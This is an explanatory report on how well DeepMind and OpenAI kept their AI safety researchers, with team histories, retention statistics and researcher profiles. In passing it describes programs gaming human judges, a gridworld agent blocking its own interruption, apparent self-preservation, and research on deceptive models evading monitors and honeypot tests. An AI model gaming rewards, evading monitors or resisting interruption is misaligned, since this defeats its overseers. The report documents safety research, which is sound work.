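# Staff retention on the AI safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI

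## The two laboratories and their safety teams

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, both set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Both also believed such a system could do great harm, and by the end of 2016 each employed a few researchers to work on preventing that harm. The two teams had similar aims, recruited from overlapping circles and wrote a paper together in 2017, but their staff retention differed greatly. Several of DeepMind's early safety researchers, including Victoria Krakovna and Tom Everitt, stayed for many years. OpenAI lost much of its safety staff in 2020 and 2021, and in 2024 it lost much of the team that had replaced them.

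Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other AI research group, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and is now a for-profit company under a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. A recapitalisation in October 2025 set the current terms of that arrangement.

### What a technical safety team does

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a system to score well on some measure, and the measure rarely captures everything they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind research agenda, starts from the hope that a system can learn people's intentions from data. Nobody can write down exactly what distinguishes a cat from a dog in a photograph, but a program can learn the difference from enough labelled examples. Perhaps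 a system can learn what a user wants in the same way.

Alignment is the central problem in technical AI safety, but not the only one. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the field's problems into specification (giving a system the right goal), robustness (keeping it within safe limits in unfamiliar conditions) and assurance (being able to understand and check what it is doing). DeepMind's researchers had already used these three categories in 2018, in the first post on their safety blog. Krakovna announced the blog in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018), which she posted under her forum name, Vika.

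A technical safety team consists of staff whose main job is research on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. In the early years, much of that research concerned machines that did not exist. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) still called the field "emerging", and covered both predictions of when AGI would arrive and designs for making it safe. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit she helped to found, Krakovna wrote that her work might prove very important or absolutely useless, since many of her assumptions about future systems were likely to be wrong. She also said that working inside a company informs safety research, because researchers see AI capabilities advance at first hand.

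### How the teams began

Rohin Shah, who now leads DeepMind's safety team, dates the team to 2016 in a recruitment post, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (2025). Late in 2016, Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into an AI safety group, but could not establish when the group had formed. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard, and Ortega had one in machine learning from Cambridge. Leike was also a research associate at Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had brought AI safety to a wide audience. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, worked on the group's early papers and was still its executive sponsor in 2025.

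Dario Amodei was the first leader of OpenAI's safety team. He came from Google Brain, according to OpenAI's *Team update August*, and was a main author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning systems. By his own account, he led the team from 2016 to 2018 and then moved up to direct research across the company. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote "Concrete Problems", worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led alignment research there, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

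A grant announcement shows how small this world was. In March 2017 the funder Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. It wanted close ties with companies that were explicitly working toward transformative AI, advancing the research frontier and employing top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Its disclosures added that Amodei and Christiano were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy also hoped to bring OpenAI closer to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute and Leike's second affiliation.

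Both teams appear to have been small, though firm headcounts for these years are lacking. DeepMind's team made news in 2016 by hiring three people, and the paper the two teams wrote together in 2017 had three authors from each.

### The joint paper of 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is a good example of what a technical safety team produces. It addresses the problem of specifying what a program should do. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and somebody normally has to write the formula that awards it. That formula is easy to write for a board game but hard to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and a program that maximises a slightly wrong formula may do something nobody wanted.

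Their solution was to let people judge behaviour instead of writing formulas. The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The program acts in its environment, at first at random, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of that behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare them.
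3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to assign reward to behaviour, and its output is the reward that the program in the first step tries to increase.

The link between a person's choices and the predictor is a formula from the statistics of paired comparison. If $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are two clips and $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward at each moment, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

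$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^1)}{\exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^1) + \exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^2)}$$

where each sum runs over the length of the clip. Two clips with equal totals give a probability of one half. If the first clip totals 2 and the second totals 1, the probability is about 73%. Training adjusts $\hat{r}$ until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people slip even when one clip is plainly better. To save human time they trained several predictors and asked about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most, though on some tasks this turned out to do worse than choosing pairs at random.

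On eight simulated robotics tasks, the program performed nearly as well after 700 human comparisons as one trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, and in Qbert the program never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do repeated backflips and land upright, a task with no ready-made reward formula, after 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. The team at OpenAI spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand for the same trick and got a less elegant flip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

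When the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. In another test, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only looked like a grasp to the person judging. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see. Both failures are small examples of the alignment problem, because the program found behaviour that earned predicted reward without doing the task.

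The method grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard step in training chatbots. The two teams worked on it closely together, with Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown from OpenAI, and Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic from DeepMind. Krakovna and Ortega read drafts. The paper thanks both employers for encouraging the collaboration, and the laboratories published their own accounts a day apart. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that safety research needed to be open and collaborative so that good practice would spread, and referred readers to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for background. OpenAI called the project representative of its safety team's work and said the two organisations planned to keep collaborating on long-term safety. Leike later moved from DeepMind's team to OpenAI's.

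### Size, leaders and names

DeepMind's safety team grew and changed its name. By 2022 it consisted of the Alignment team, which ran many small projects, and the Scalable Alignment team, which tried to make the most promising methods work on the largest models. By August 2024 these had become the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), led by Anca Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. In a discussion of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), the team's summary of its work, a member said the team had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who is counted. It had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, which implies that it was about half as large at the start of 2023. The only estimate for OpenAI's safety team comes from an outsider, Shah, who thought it had varied drastically in size but was probably similar to DeepMind's before people started to leave.

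OpenAI's safety teams are harder to trace. In July 2023 the company created the Superalignment team, under Leike and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to align systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. OpenAI had disbanded the team by the end of May 2024. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, AGI Readiness ended in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026, and in July 2026 the safety teams came under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Glaese was already head of alignment (ThePrint, *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models, but a company spokesperson denied this to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the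 team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

| Laboratory | Team | Period | Leaders and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | AI safety group, or technical AI safety team | from 2016 | Founding team, with Legg as senior researcher |
| DeepMind | Alignment; Scalable Alignment | by 2022 | Two halves of the technical AGI safety effort |
| DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) | by August 2024 to present | Shah leads it in 2026; severe harms from advanced AI |
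| OpenAI | Safety team | from 2016 | Amodei until 2018 |
| OpenAI | Alignment team (first) | until 2023 | Christiano until 2021, then Leike |
| OpenAI | Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike; systems smarter than people |
| OpenAI | Safety Systems | to present | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke from 2024, Saachi Jain from July 2026; safety of OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI | Preparedness | end disputed | Catastrophic risks from new models |
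| OpenAI | AGI Readiness | until October 2024 | Miles Brundage; policy advice |
| OpenAI | Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Joshua Achiam; promoting the company's mission |
| OpenAI | Alignment team (present) | in place in 2026 | Glaese; keeping capable systems controllable |

Despite their similar names, OpenAI's Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams had different jobs. Superalignment researched how to control powerful systems. Mission Alignment, which The Next Web calls its successor, was a group of seven whose task was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

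The aims of the present teams still look much alike. OpenAI's 2026 job advertisement *Program Manager, Alignment* lists its aims as AI systems that follow human intent, avoid catastrophic behaviour and remain controllable as their capabilities grow. In Shah and Farquhar's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, ASAT's members describe themselves as DeepMind's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Much of their recent research concerns whether people can detect a model's bad intentions by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. They have also investigated suspicious behaviour after it occurred, and in one case found that apparent self-preservation came from ambiguous instructions. Within the shared aim, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that ASAT gives more weight than its counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic,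 a rival laboratory, to future systems much more capable than today's. They were writing to attract applicants who would like that approach.

### Who falls outside the count

Press reports of "safety" departures often include people who never worked on a technical safety team. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (August 2026) listed four departures from OpenAI's "safety and alignment teams", but judging by their jobs, only two of the four should be counted. Heidecke had run Safety Systems, and Sandhini Agarwal had led safety teams. The other two were Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Achiam, whose last post was chief futurist.

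Policy and governance staff study what governments and companies should do about AI, and ethics staff consider its broader effects on society. Content moderation, which companies usually call trust and safety, deals with people's misuse of a product. Security staff protect models and computer systems from intruders. All of them work with technical safety researchers, but the companies' own documents show that they are separate groups. OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, another job advertisement, lists trust and safety, policy and the rest of research as groups the successful candidate will coordinate with. At DeepMind, Dafoe was one of ASAT's leaders and also ran a governance team, but Shah excludes that team from his estimate of what Google spends on technical AGI safety.

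Research on today's products is harder to classify. Shah also leaves out colleagues who work on robustness or on improving RLHF, although he considers their work clearly relevant. OpenAI's advertisement makes those subjects central to its safety research job. A count that includes all of OpenAI's Safety Systems staff should therefore also include Gemini Safety, the separate DeepMind group that handles safety training for Google's current models. Otherwise OpenAI would appear to have more safety staff, and more who could leave, because of how it organises its teams.

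The count also excludes general research staff, even those who care a great deal about safety, so it leaves out Amodei, the best-known person to leave. By then he had overseen all of OpenAI's research, including the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, for about two years, and OpenAI (2020) announced his departure as that of a vice president of research. He was no longer safety staff by job title, though he had founded the safety team's research programme and several of the team's members left at about the same time.

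## What retention means and how large the gap is

Reporters and analysts use "retention" to mean several things, and the choice of measure can change which of two employers ranks higher. DeepMind's retention over two years is 11 percentage points higher than OpenAI's, according to the best company-wide figure. That moderate gap is smaller than OpenAI's losses of safety staff in 2024 would suggest.

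### Retention, turnover and the hiring ratio

A retention rate follows a fixed group of people, or cohort, and gives the share of them still in place after a stated time:

$$R(t) = \frac{N_t}{N_0}$$

Retention after $t$ years is $R(t) = N_t/N_0$, where $N_0$ is the size of the group at the start and $N_t$ is the number of those same people who remain. People who join later are not counted. If an employer loses the same share of the remaining group each year, its yearly retention rate is $R(t)^{1/t}$. At that constant rate, a company that has kept 64% of a group after two years kept 80% each year, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

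Turnover covers everyone on the payroll. It is the number of departures in a period, $D$, divided by the average headcount, for which the mean of the headcounts at the start and end ($H_0$ and $H_1$) usually serves:

$$T = \frac{D}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H_0 + H_1)}$$

The arrivals-to-departures ratio, $A/D$, is the number of people who joined in a period divided by the number who left. It is a poor guide to losses because a company can raise it just by hiring. Suppose two teams start the year with 30 people each. One hires 30 people and loses 15 of its original members, while the other hires three and loses three. The first team's ratio is 2 and the second's is 1, even though the first lost five times as many people.

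| | Expanding team | Stable team |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount at start | 30 | 30 |
| Arrivals | 30 | 3 |
| Departures, all from the original 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Headcount at end | 45 | 30 |
| One-year retention of the original 30 | 50% | 90% |
| Turnover | 40% | 10% |
| Arrivals-to-departures ratio | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The expanding team has lost half of the people who knew its work, yet it has grown by 50% and has the better ratio.

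Something similar happened with Meta in 2025. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) rested on the finding that two engineers had joined Meta over the past year for each one who left, which is a hiring ratio. The data came from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology. Three months earlier, SignalFire (2025) had put Meta's two-year retention at 64%, the lowest of the four companies it compared. (That figure covered all of Meta's staff, and the ratio covered only engineers.)

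The ratio can also fall without more people leaving. A laboratory that hires 240 people and loses 20 has a ratio of 12 to 1. If it hires only 40 the next year and again loses 20, the ratio drops to 2 to 1.

### Leaving the team without leaving the company

Each of these measures also depends on whether a study counts departures from the safety team or only from the company. Someone who moves from alignment research to a product group has left the team but not the company, and most published figures would not include the move.

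The two counts can differ widely, as they do for the group behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. By August 2026, 13 of the 29 named authors on the AlphaFold2 paper had left DeepMind, according to Nolan's Fortune article *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). The other 16, or 55%, were still there about five years after the paper came out. But the Financial Times had reported in July that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors within the previous year, some of them to Gemini, Google's main family of models. Retention on the original project was therefore well below 55%.

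People who leave a safety team may still work on safety. Farquhar and Shah mention that many former members of ASAT, DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, still do so full-time, some elsewhere in DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI or the UK's AI Security Institute. Work can also move between teams. In 2024 ASAT did much of the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for handling severe risks from new models. By July 2026, they wrote, a huge number of teams across Google shared that work, so a researcher could have left ASAT in those two years and kept doing much the same job.

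Reorganisations make team counts even less reliable. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, August 2026) reported that Google would soon move about 90 AI responsibility staff from DeepMind to the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. The move would cut DeepMind's headcount by about 90 even if nobody resigned. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, so the team's retention fell to zero even though some members stayed at the company.

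Company retention overstates how many safety researchers stay in safety work, because it includes people who have moved to other work at the same company. Team retention understates it, because researchers can be counted as having left when their team's name or reporting line changes. Nearly all the available statistics measure company retention.

### SignalFire's two-year retention rates

In May 2025, SignalFire published the most widely quoted comparison. Among people who had joined each company at least two years earlier, it calculated the share who stayed at least two years. Assuming each company lost the same share in both years, these rates convert to the following yearly losses.

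| Company | Two-year retention | Implied loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% |
| DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% |
| Meta | 64% | 20.0% |

On these figures, OpenAI lost new staff about one and a half times as fast as DeepMind did. Neither rate is extraordinary for the industry. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that just over 52% of engineers at large technology companies stayed for four years, a loss of about 15% a year. DeepMind did somewhat better than that and OpenAI somewhat worse. SignalFire (2026) gives a lower figure, about 9% a year, for engineers at 12 of the largest technology companies, but that is a turnover rate, so it includes long-serving staff, who tend to leave less often than people in their first two years.

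News reports sometimes changed the definition. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes the 80% as the retention rate for employees "hired over the last two years". That group would include people who had joined only a month before and had barely had time to leave. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* is closer to SignalFire's wording, describing the Anthropic cohort as people who joined between 2021 and early 2023.

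If SignalFire used the same dates for OpenAI, the 67% leaves out everybody who joined before 2021, including the safety researchers who left in 2020 and 2021. It also counts anyone who stayed for two years and then left as retained. Jan Leike took over OpenAI's alignment team in 2021 and resigned in May 2024, so he would probably count as retained.

SignalFire drew its data from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and do not always update. This may have made DeepMind's retention look better than it was. DeepMind was reportedly holding some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to 12 months on full pay (Nolan, 2025). A researcher who resigned after 18 months and then spent a year on paid leave might still have listed DeepMind as their employer at the two-year mark. But someone who moved from DeepMind to another part of Google may have appeared as a leaver, since SignalFire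 chose companies with separate LinkedIn pages.

SignalFire is an investor with about $3 billion in assets, and it uses its reports to advertise the data platform that helps the companies it backs recruit. This is a reason to be wary of its praise for Anthropic's culture, which it offers as a model for other employers, but a weaker reason to doubt its ranking of DeepMind against OpenAI. Its figures cover all staff, from recruiters to research scientists, and do not separate out the safety teams, which is a more serious limitation for this comparison.

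In the same report, SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. DeepMind's higher ratio does not mean that it lost a larger share of its engineers, because the ratio can also be high when very few people leave Anthropic for DeepMind.

### Zeki's hiring ratios

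More recent figures are less favourable to DeepMind. In June 2026 a columnist at Fortune (2026) recalled DeepMind bragging that nobody ever left, and wrote that this was certainly no longer the case. Two months later Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the market for technical staff, gave Fortune data on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki found that DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures had fallen from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. For 2025, it put the ratio at 22 to 1 for Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 for OpenAI and 3 to 1 for Meta.

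It would be wrong to conclude from this that OpenAI now keeps its researchers better than DeepMind does, because the two have grown at very different speeds. Zeki estimates that OpenAI's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 97% a year since 2022, Anthropic's by 152% and DeepMind's by 27%. Since growth is arrivals minus departures, the growth rate and the ratio together give a rough number of departures:

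$$D = \frac{H_1 - H_0}{A/D - 1}$$

If OpenAI started a year with 100 researchers and engineers, it would add a net 97. At 4.7 net additions per departure, about 21 people would leave. Average headcount over the year would be about 149, so turnover would be around 14%, even with nearly six arrivals for every departure. The same calculation gives about 4% for Anthropic. These estimates are approximate because they combine a growth rate averaged over several years with a ratio from one of those years, but OpenAI's is not far from the 18% implied by SignalFire's data.

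DeepMind's estimated turnover depends almost entirely on how fast the company is growing now. In 2026 it was adding only two people for each one it lost. At that ratio, growth of 10% a year would mean turnover of about 10%, and growth of 27%, the long-run average, would mean about 24%. The long-run average is probably too high for 2026, given that ratio.

Part of the fall in DeepMind's ratio may therefore reflect weaker hiring. Zeki found that DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa dropped from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, the steepest fall it recorded for any major AI laboratory in any region. Departures clearly contributed too. Nolan's 2026 article lists many senior people who left that summer, and current and former staff told her about falling morale and aggressive offers from rivals. Of those who left DeepMind in the 12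 months before the study, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

The starting ratio of 12 to 1, for spring 2023, may also be too high, because Zeki may have counted the researchers who came over in that year's merger with Google Brain as arrivals. The final figure covers an unfinished quarter, since Zeki compiled its data in August.

Like SignalFire, Zeki relied on public information and did not isolate safety staff. It also left out managers and executives, so it could miss the departure of a team's leader. SignalFire's August 2025 study reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each hired two to three engineers for each one who left, while Zeki's ratios for that year were 22, 5.7 and 3 respectively. Different definitions of an engineer and different periods probably explain some of the difference, but a sevenfold disagreement about Anthropic is a good reason not to rely on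 any single ratio.

### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

The only published count of losses among OpenAI's safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined the company in 2022 and quit in April 2024. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. He described the departures as gradual and uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up".

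SignalFire's company-wide rate gives a sense of how unusual this was. If 30 people left OpenAI at the same rate as its other staff, the expected loss in one year would be

$$30 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{0.67}\right) \approx 5.4$$

Kokotajlo's numbers imply a net loss of about 14 people, or 47% of the group, which is more than two and a half times the expected loss for a full year. He was describing less than a year, and the expected loss over eight months would be under four. At DeepMind's company-wide rate, a team of 30 would lose about 3.5 people in a year.

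The estimate has several weaknesses. Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI who had left four months before he gave it, and both of his numbers are round. He spoke of people working on issues related to AGI safety, which may include governance researchers like himself as well as technical staff. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, and it is unclear whether he counted them among the 16. If he did not, fewer than 14 people left the company. If the 16 include safety researchers hired that year, the estimate misses one departure for each of them. The rate used for comparison is also an imperfect match, since it describes people in their first two years at the company and many of the 30 had been there longer.

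The count is more believable because Goldman lists ten people by name as having left between May and August, including Leike, Ilya Sutskever and Jeffrey Wu. That is nearly twice the loss expected in a whole year, and it does not depend on Kokotajlo's memory of how many colleagues remained. Unless the original group was considerably larger than 30, OpenAI lost safety staff in 2024 much faster than it lost staff in general.

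There is no equivalent count for DeepMind. Its safety team grew fast in the same year, but a team can grow while losing many of its members or none, as the two imaginary teams show.

### The authors of two papers

Tracking named people keeps new hires from affecting the count, and a paper's author list provides a group that is fixed at publication. One early safety paper from each laboratory has eight authors.

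DeepMind's paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), describes a set of small worlds, like chessboards, built to test whether a learning program behaves safely. Each world had a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers actually wanted. In one, the program could get more reward by pressing a button that stopped people from interrupting it. Two standard learning programs became good at collecting the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score in the worlds where the reward and the score differed.

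OpenAI's paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), applied the method from the two laboratories' joint 2017 paper to the language model GPT-2. People chose the best of four passages instead of the better of two clips. With 5,000 comparisons, the system could write in a more positive or more descriptive style. With 60,000, it learned to summarise articles, mostly by copying whole sentences from them. The researchers suspected that it was exploiting shortcuts their human judges took.

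The table gives each author's position five years after publication (November 2022 for the DeepMind paper and September 2024 for OpenAI's) and in late 2026.

| Author | Laboratory | After five years | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind | Stayed | Stayed |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | Stayed | Probably stayed; there in April 2025 |
| Tom Everitt | DeepMind | Probably stayed | Probably stayed; latest evidence from 2024 or earlier |
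| Jan Leike | DeepMind | Left | Left |
| Miljan Martic | DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pedro Ortega | DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown |
| Andrew Lefrancq | DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown |
| Laurent Orseau | DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Left | Left |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Left | Left |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI | Left | Left |
| Jeffrey Wu | OpenAI | Left | Left |
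| Daniel Ziegler | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nisan Stiennon | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tom Brown | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alec Radford | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence that these researchers stayed varies in quality. In November 2026 Krakovna still described herself as a research scientist working on AI safety at DeepMind, and her profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists her as a member of ASAT. Google DeepMind (2025) gave Legg's title as chief AGI scientist and described him as the leader of its AGI Safety Council. Stockholm University's *He became an AI researcher*, an undated profile of Everitt, a former student, describes him as working at DeepMind. It was online by April 2024. ASAT's July 2026 summary still included research on causal alignment, his field, but did not name him.

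The departures are better documented. Amodei and Christiano had both left OpenAI by the end of 2021. Amodei now runs Anthropic, where Leike joined him from OpenAI in 2024. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, the reverse of Leike's earlier move. In a forum profile, he describes himself as leader of DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team, which had become part of ASAT by August 2024, so he must have left OpenAI within the five years. Wu only just counts as having left by that date, since he resigned in the months before September 2024.

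Three of DeepMind's eight authors stayed or probably stayed, one left, and the status of the other four is unknown. Four of OpenAI's eight left, and the status of the other four is unknown.

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to judge whether a difference between two small groups could be due to chance. Suppose that $k$ of the 16 authors stayed and that the employer made no difference, so that every set of $k$ people was equally likely to be the stayers. There are $\binom{16}{k}$ such sets, and $\binom{8}{k}$ of them consist entirely of DeepMind authors. The probability that all the stayers would come from DeepMind is then

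$$p = \frac{\binom{8}{k}}{\binom{16}{k}}$$

| DeepMind authors who stayed, if no OpenAI author did | Sets drawn only from DeepMind | All possible sets | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 560 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 1,820 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 56 | 4,368 | 0.013 |

Researchers often treat a result as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The difference in retention is not significant by that standard when only the three people who stayed or probably stayed are counted, but one more would make it significant.

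These probabilities assume that the four untraced OpenAI authors left, which is uncertain. If one of them stayed, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance rises to 0.28 with three DeepMind stayers, 0.14 with four and 0.06 with five. Excluding all eight untraced people leaves three stayers out of four at DeepMind and none out of four at OpenAI, and the probability is then 0.07. Excluding them also introduces a bias, because people who stay in one place for a decade may be easier to trace than people who move.

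Another assumption is that each person decided independently, but colleagues often do not. Several members of OpenAI's safety team left at about the same time as Amodei, and a group that leaves together over one dispute is closer to one decision than to several. If the eight OpenAI authors represent only four separate decisions, the three values in the table become 0.25, 0.14 and 0.07, none of which is significant.

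The choice of papers is a bigger problem, because it was already well known that Krakovna and Everitt had stayed at DeepMind and that Amodei and Christiano had left OpenAI. A pair of papers with those names was therefore likely to show a gap, and the test is valid only for groups chosen without knowledge of the outcome. The one-sided form used here is also valid only if someone predicted the direction of the difference in advance. Otherwise, the values in the table should be doubled.

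Choosing the joint paper of 2017 instead would have given a much weaker result. Of its three DeepMind authors, Legg stayed, Leike left, and Martic's status is unknown. Of its three OpenAI authors, Amodei and Christiano left, and Brown's status is unknown. If the one known stayer were equally likely to be any of the six, the probability that he came from DeepMind would be 0.5.

The two cohorts also differ in other ways. Legg, as a founder, had unusual reasons to stay. Without him, two of DeepMind's remaining seven authors are known or probable stayers, which raises the probability to 0.20. At OpenAI, Radford was the lead author of the GPT-2 paper and Amodei was already directing research across the company, so neither was a typical member of a safety team. As of late 2026, DeepMind's authors have had nine years to leave and OpenAI's have had seven, which biases the comparison against DeepMind.

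Even a real difference in company-wide retention would be hard to see in groups this small, because a gap of one or two people in eight could easily arise by chance. If SignalFire's two-year rates held for five years, about 54% of a DeepMind cohort and 37% of an OpenAI cohort would remain, or 4.3 and 2.9 people out of eight. The retention rate for the AlphaFold2 authors, 55%, is very close to the DeepMind figure. A sounder test would need a complete list of both laboratories' safety papers from a set period, compiled before anyone checked where the authors work now.

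## Who stayed and who left at DeepMind

DeepMind's reputation for keeping its safety researchers is based on a few long careers, mainly those of Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt and Shane Legg. But Jan Leike, who arrived with Krakovna, left by 2021, and Geoffrey Irving, who led half of the safety effort, left in 2023. In September 2026 two more researchers announced that they had resigned, and both warned that AI could do enormous harm.

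| Researcher | Role at DeepMind | Latest evidence there, or departure | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria Krakovna | Research scientist from late 2016 | There in November 2026 | |
| Tom Everitt | Research scientist; causal theory of AI systems | There in April 2025 | |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder and chief AGI scientist | There in April 2025 | |
| Rohin Shah | Leader of the safety team | There in July 2026 | |
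| Jan Leike | Research scientist from late 2016 | Left by 2021 | OpenAI, later Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Irving | Leader of Scalable Alignment | Left in December 2023 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Alex Turner | Safety researcher | Left after April 2025 | |
| Bilal Chughtai | Research engineer | Left in July 2026 | BlueDot Impact |
| Josh Engels | Research scientist | Left in August 2026 | METR |

### Victoria Krakovna

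Krakovna became interested in AI safety as a graduate student. In her profile for the Future of Life Institute, she credits the rationality community, a network of people who try to improve their reasoning, with convincing her that the long-term future and AI safety mattered. Meeting AI researchers at the institute's events led her to move her thesis toward machine learning, and she studied how to build models whose workings people can follow. She had been an engineer at Google, according to Business Insider.

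Her early work at DeepMind concerned badly specified goals. She studied side effects, the damage a program does because its goal leaves out something people care about. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust loses no reward by knocking over a vase to reach the dust sooner. She also studied specification gaming, in which a program follows its instructions literally without doing the intended task, like the robot in the 2017 joint paper that only seemed to grasp an object. A copy of her publication list on Longterm Wiki includes papers on programs that tamper with the feedback they learn from, and on goal misgeneralisation, in which a program learns a goal that fits its training but makes it act wrongly in new situations.

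Around 2022 Krakovna wrote about how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. An interview, *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, The Sharp Left Turn*, covers three of her posts from this period. One set out the DeepMind alignment team's opinions on "AGI Ruin", a list by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Another refined the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Krakovna was publicly discussing the risk of human extinction about four years before two of her colleagues resigned and warned of it.

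She now tests real models. Her profile for MATS, the training programme where she mentors researchers, lists her main subjects as deceptive alignment and AI control. A deceptively aligned model has goals its developers did not intend and behaves well only because it expects to be caught otherwise. AI control consists of safeguards meant to work even if a model is acting against the people who run it.

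Tests for deception have to establish whether a model could deceive its developers if it tried, and whether it would if it had the chance. In a 2025 paper, Krakovna and eight colleagues addressed the first question by measuring stealth (whether a model can get round a monitor) and situational awareness (whether it understands its own circumstances well enough to plan deception). The second question is harder to answer because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. One approach is a honeypot, a situation that offers the model an apparent opportunity for sabotage. Shah and Farquhar say the team builds its honeypots from real situations that arose in use, to make them harder to recognise. They doubt that the method would catch a very competent schemer but think it might catch an early, clumsier one.

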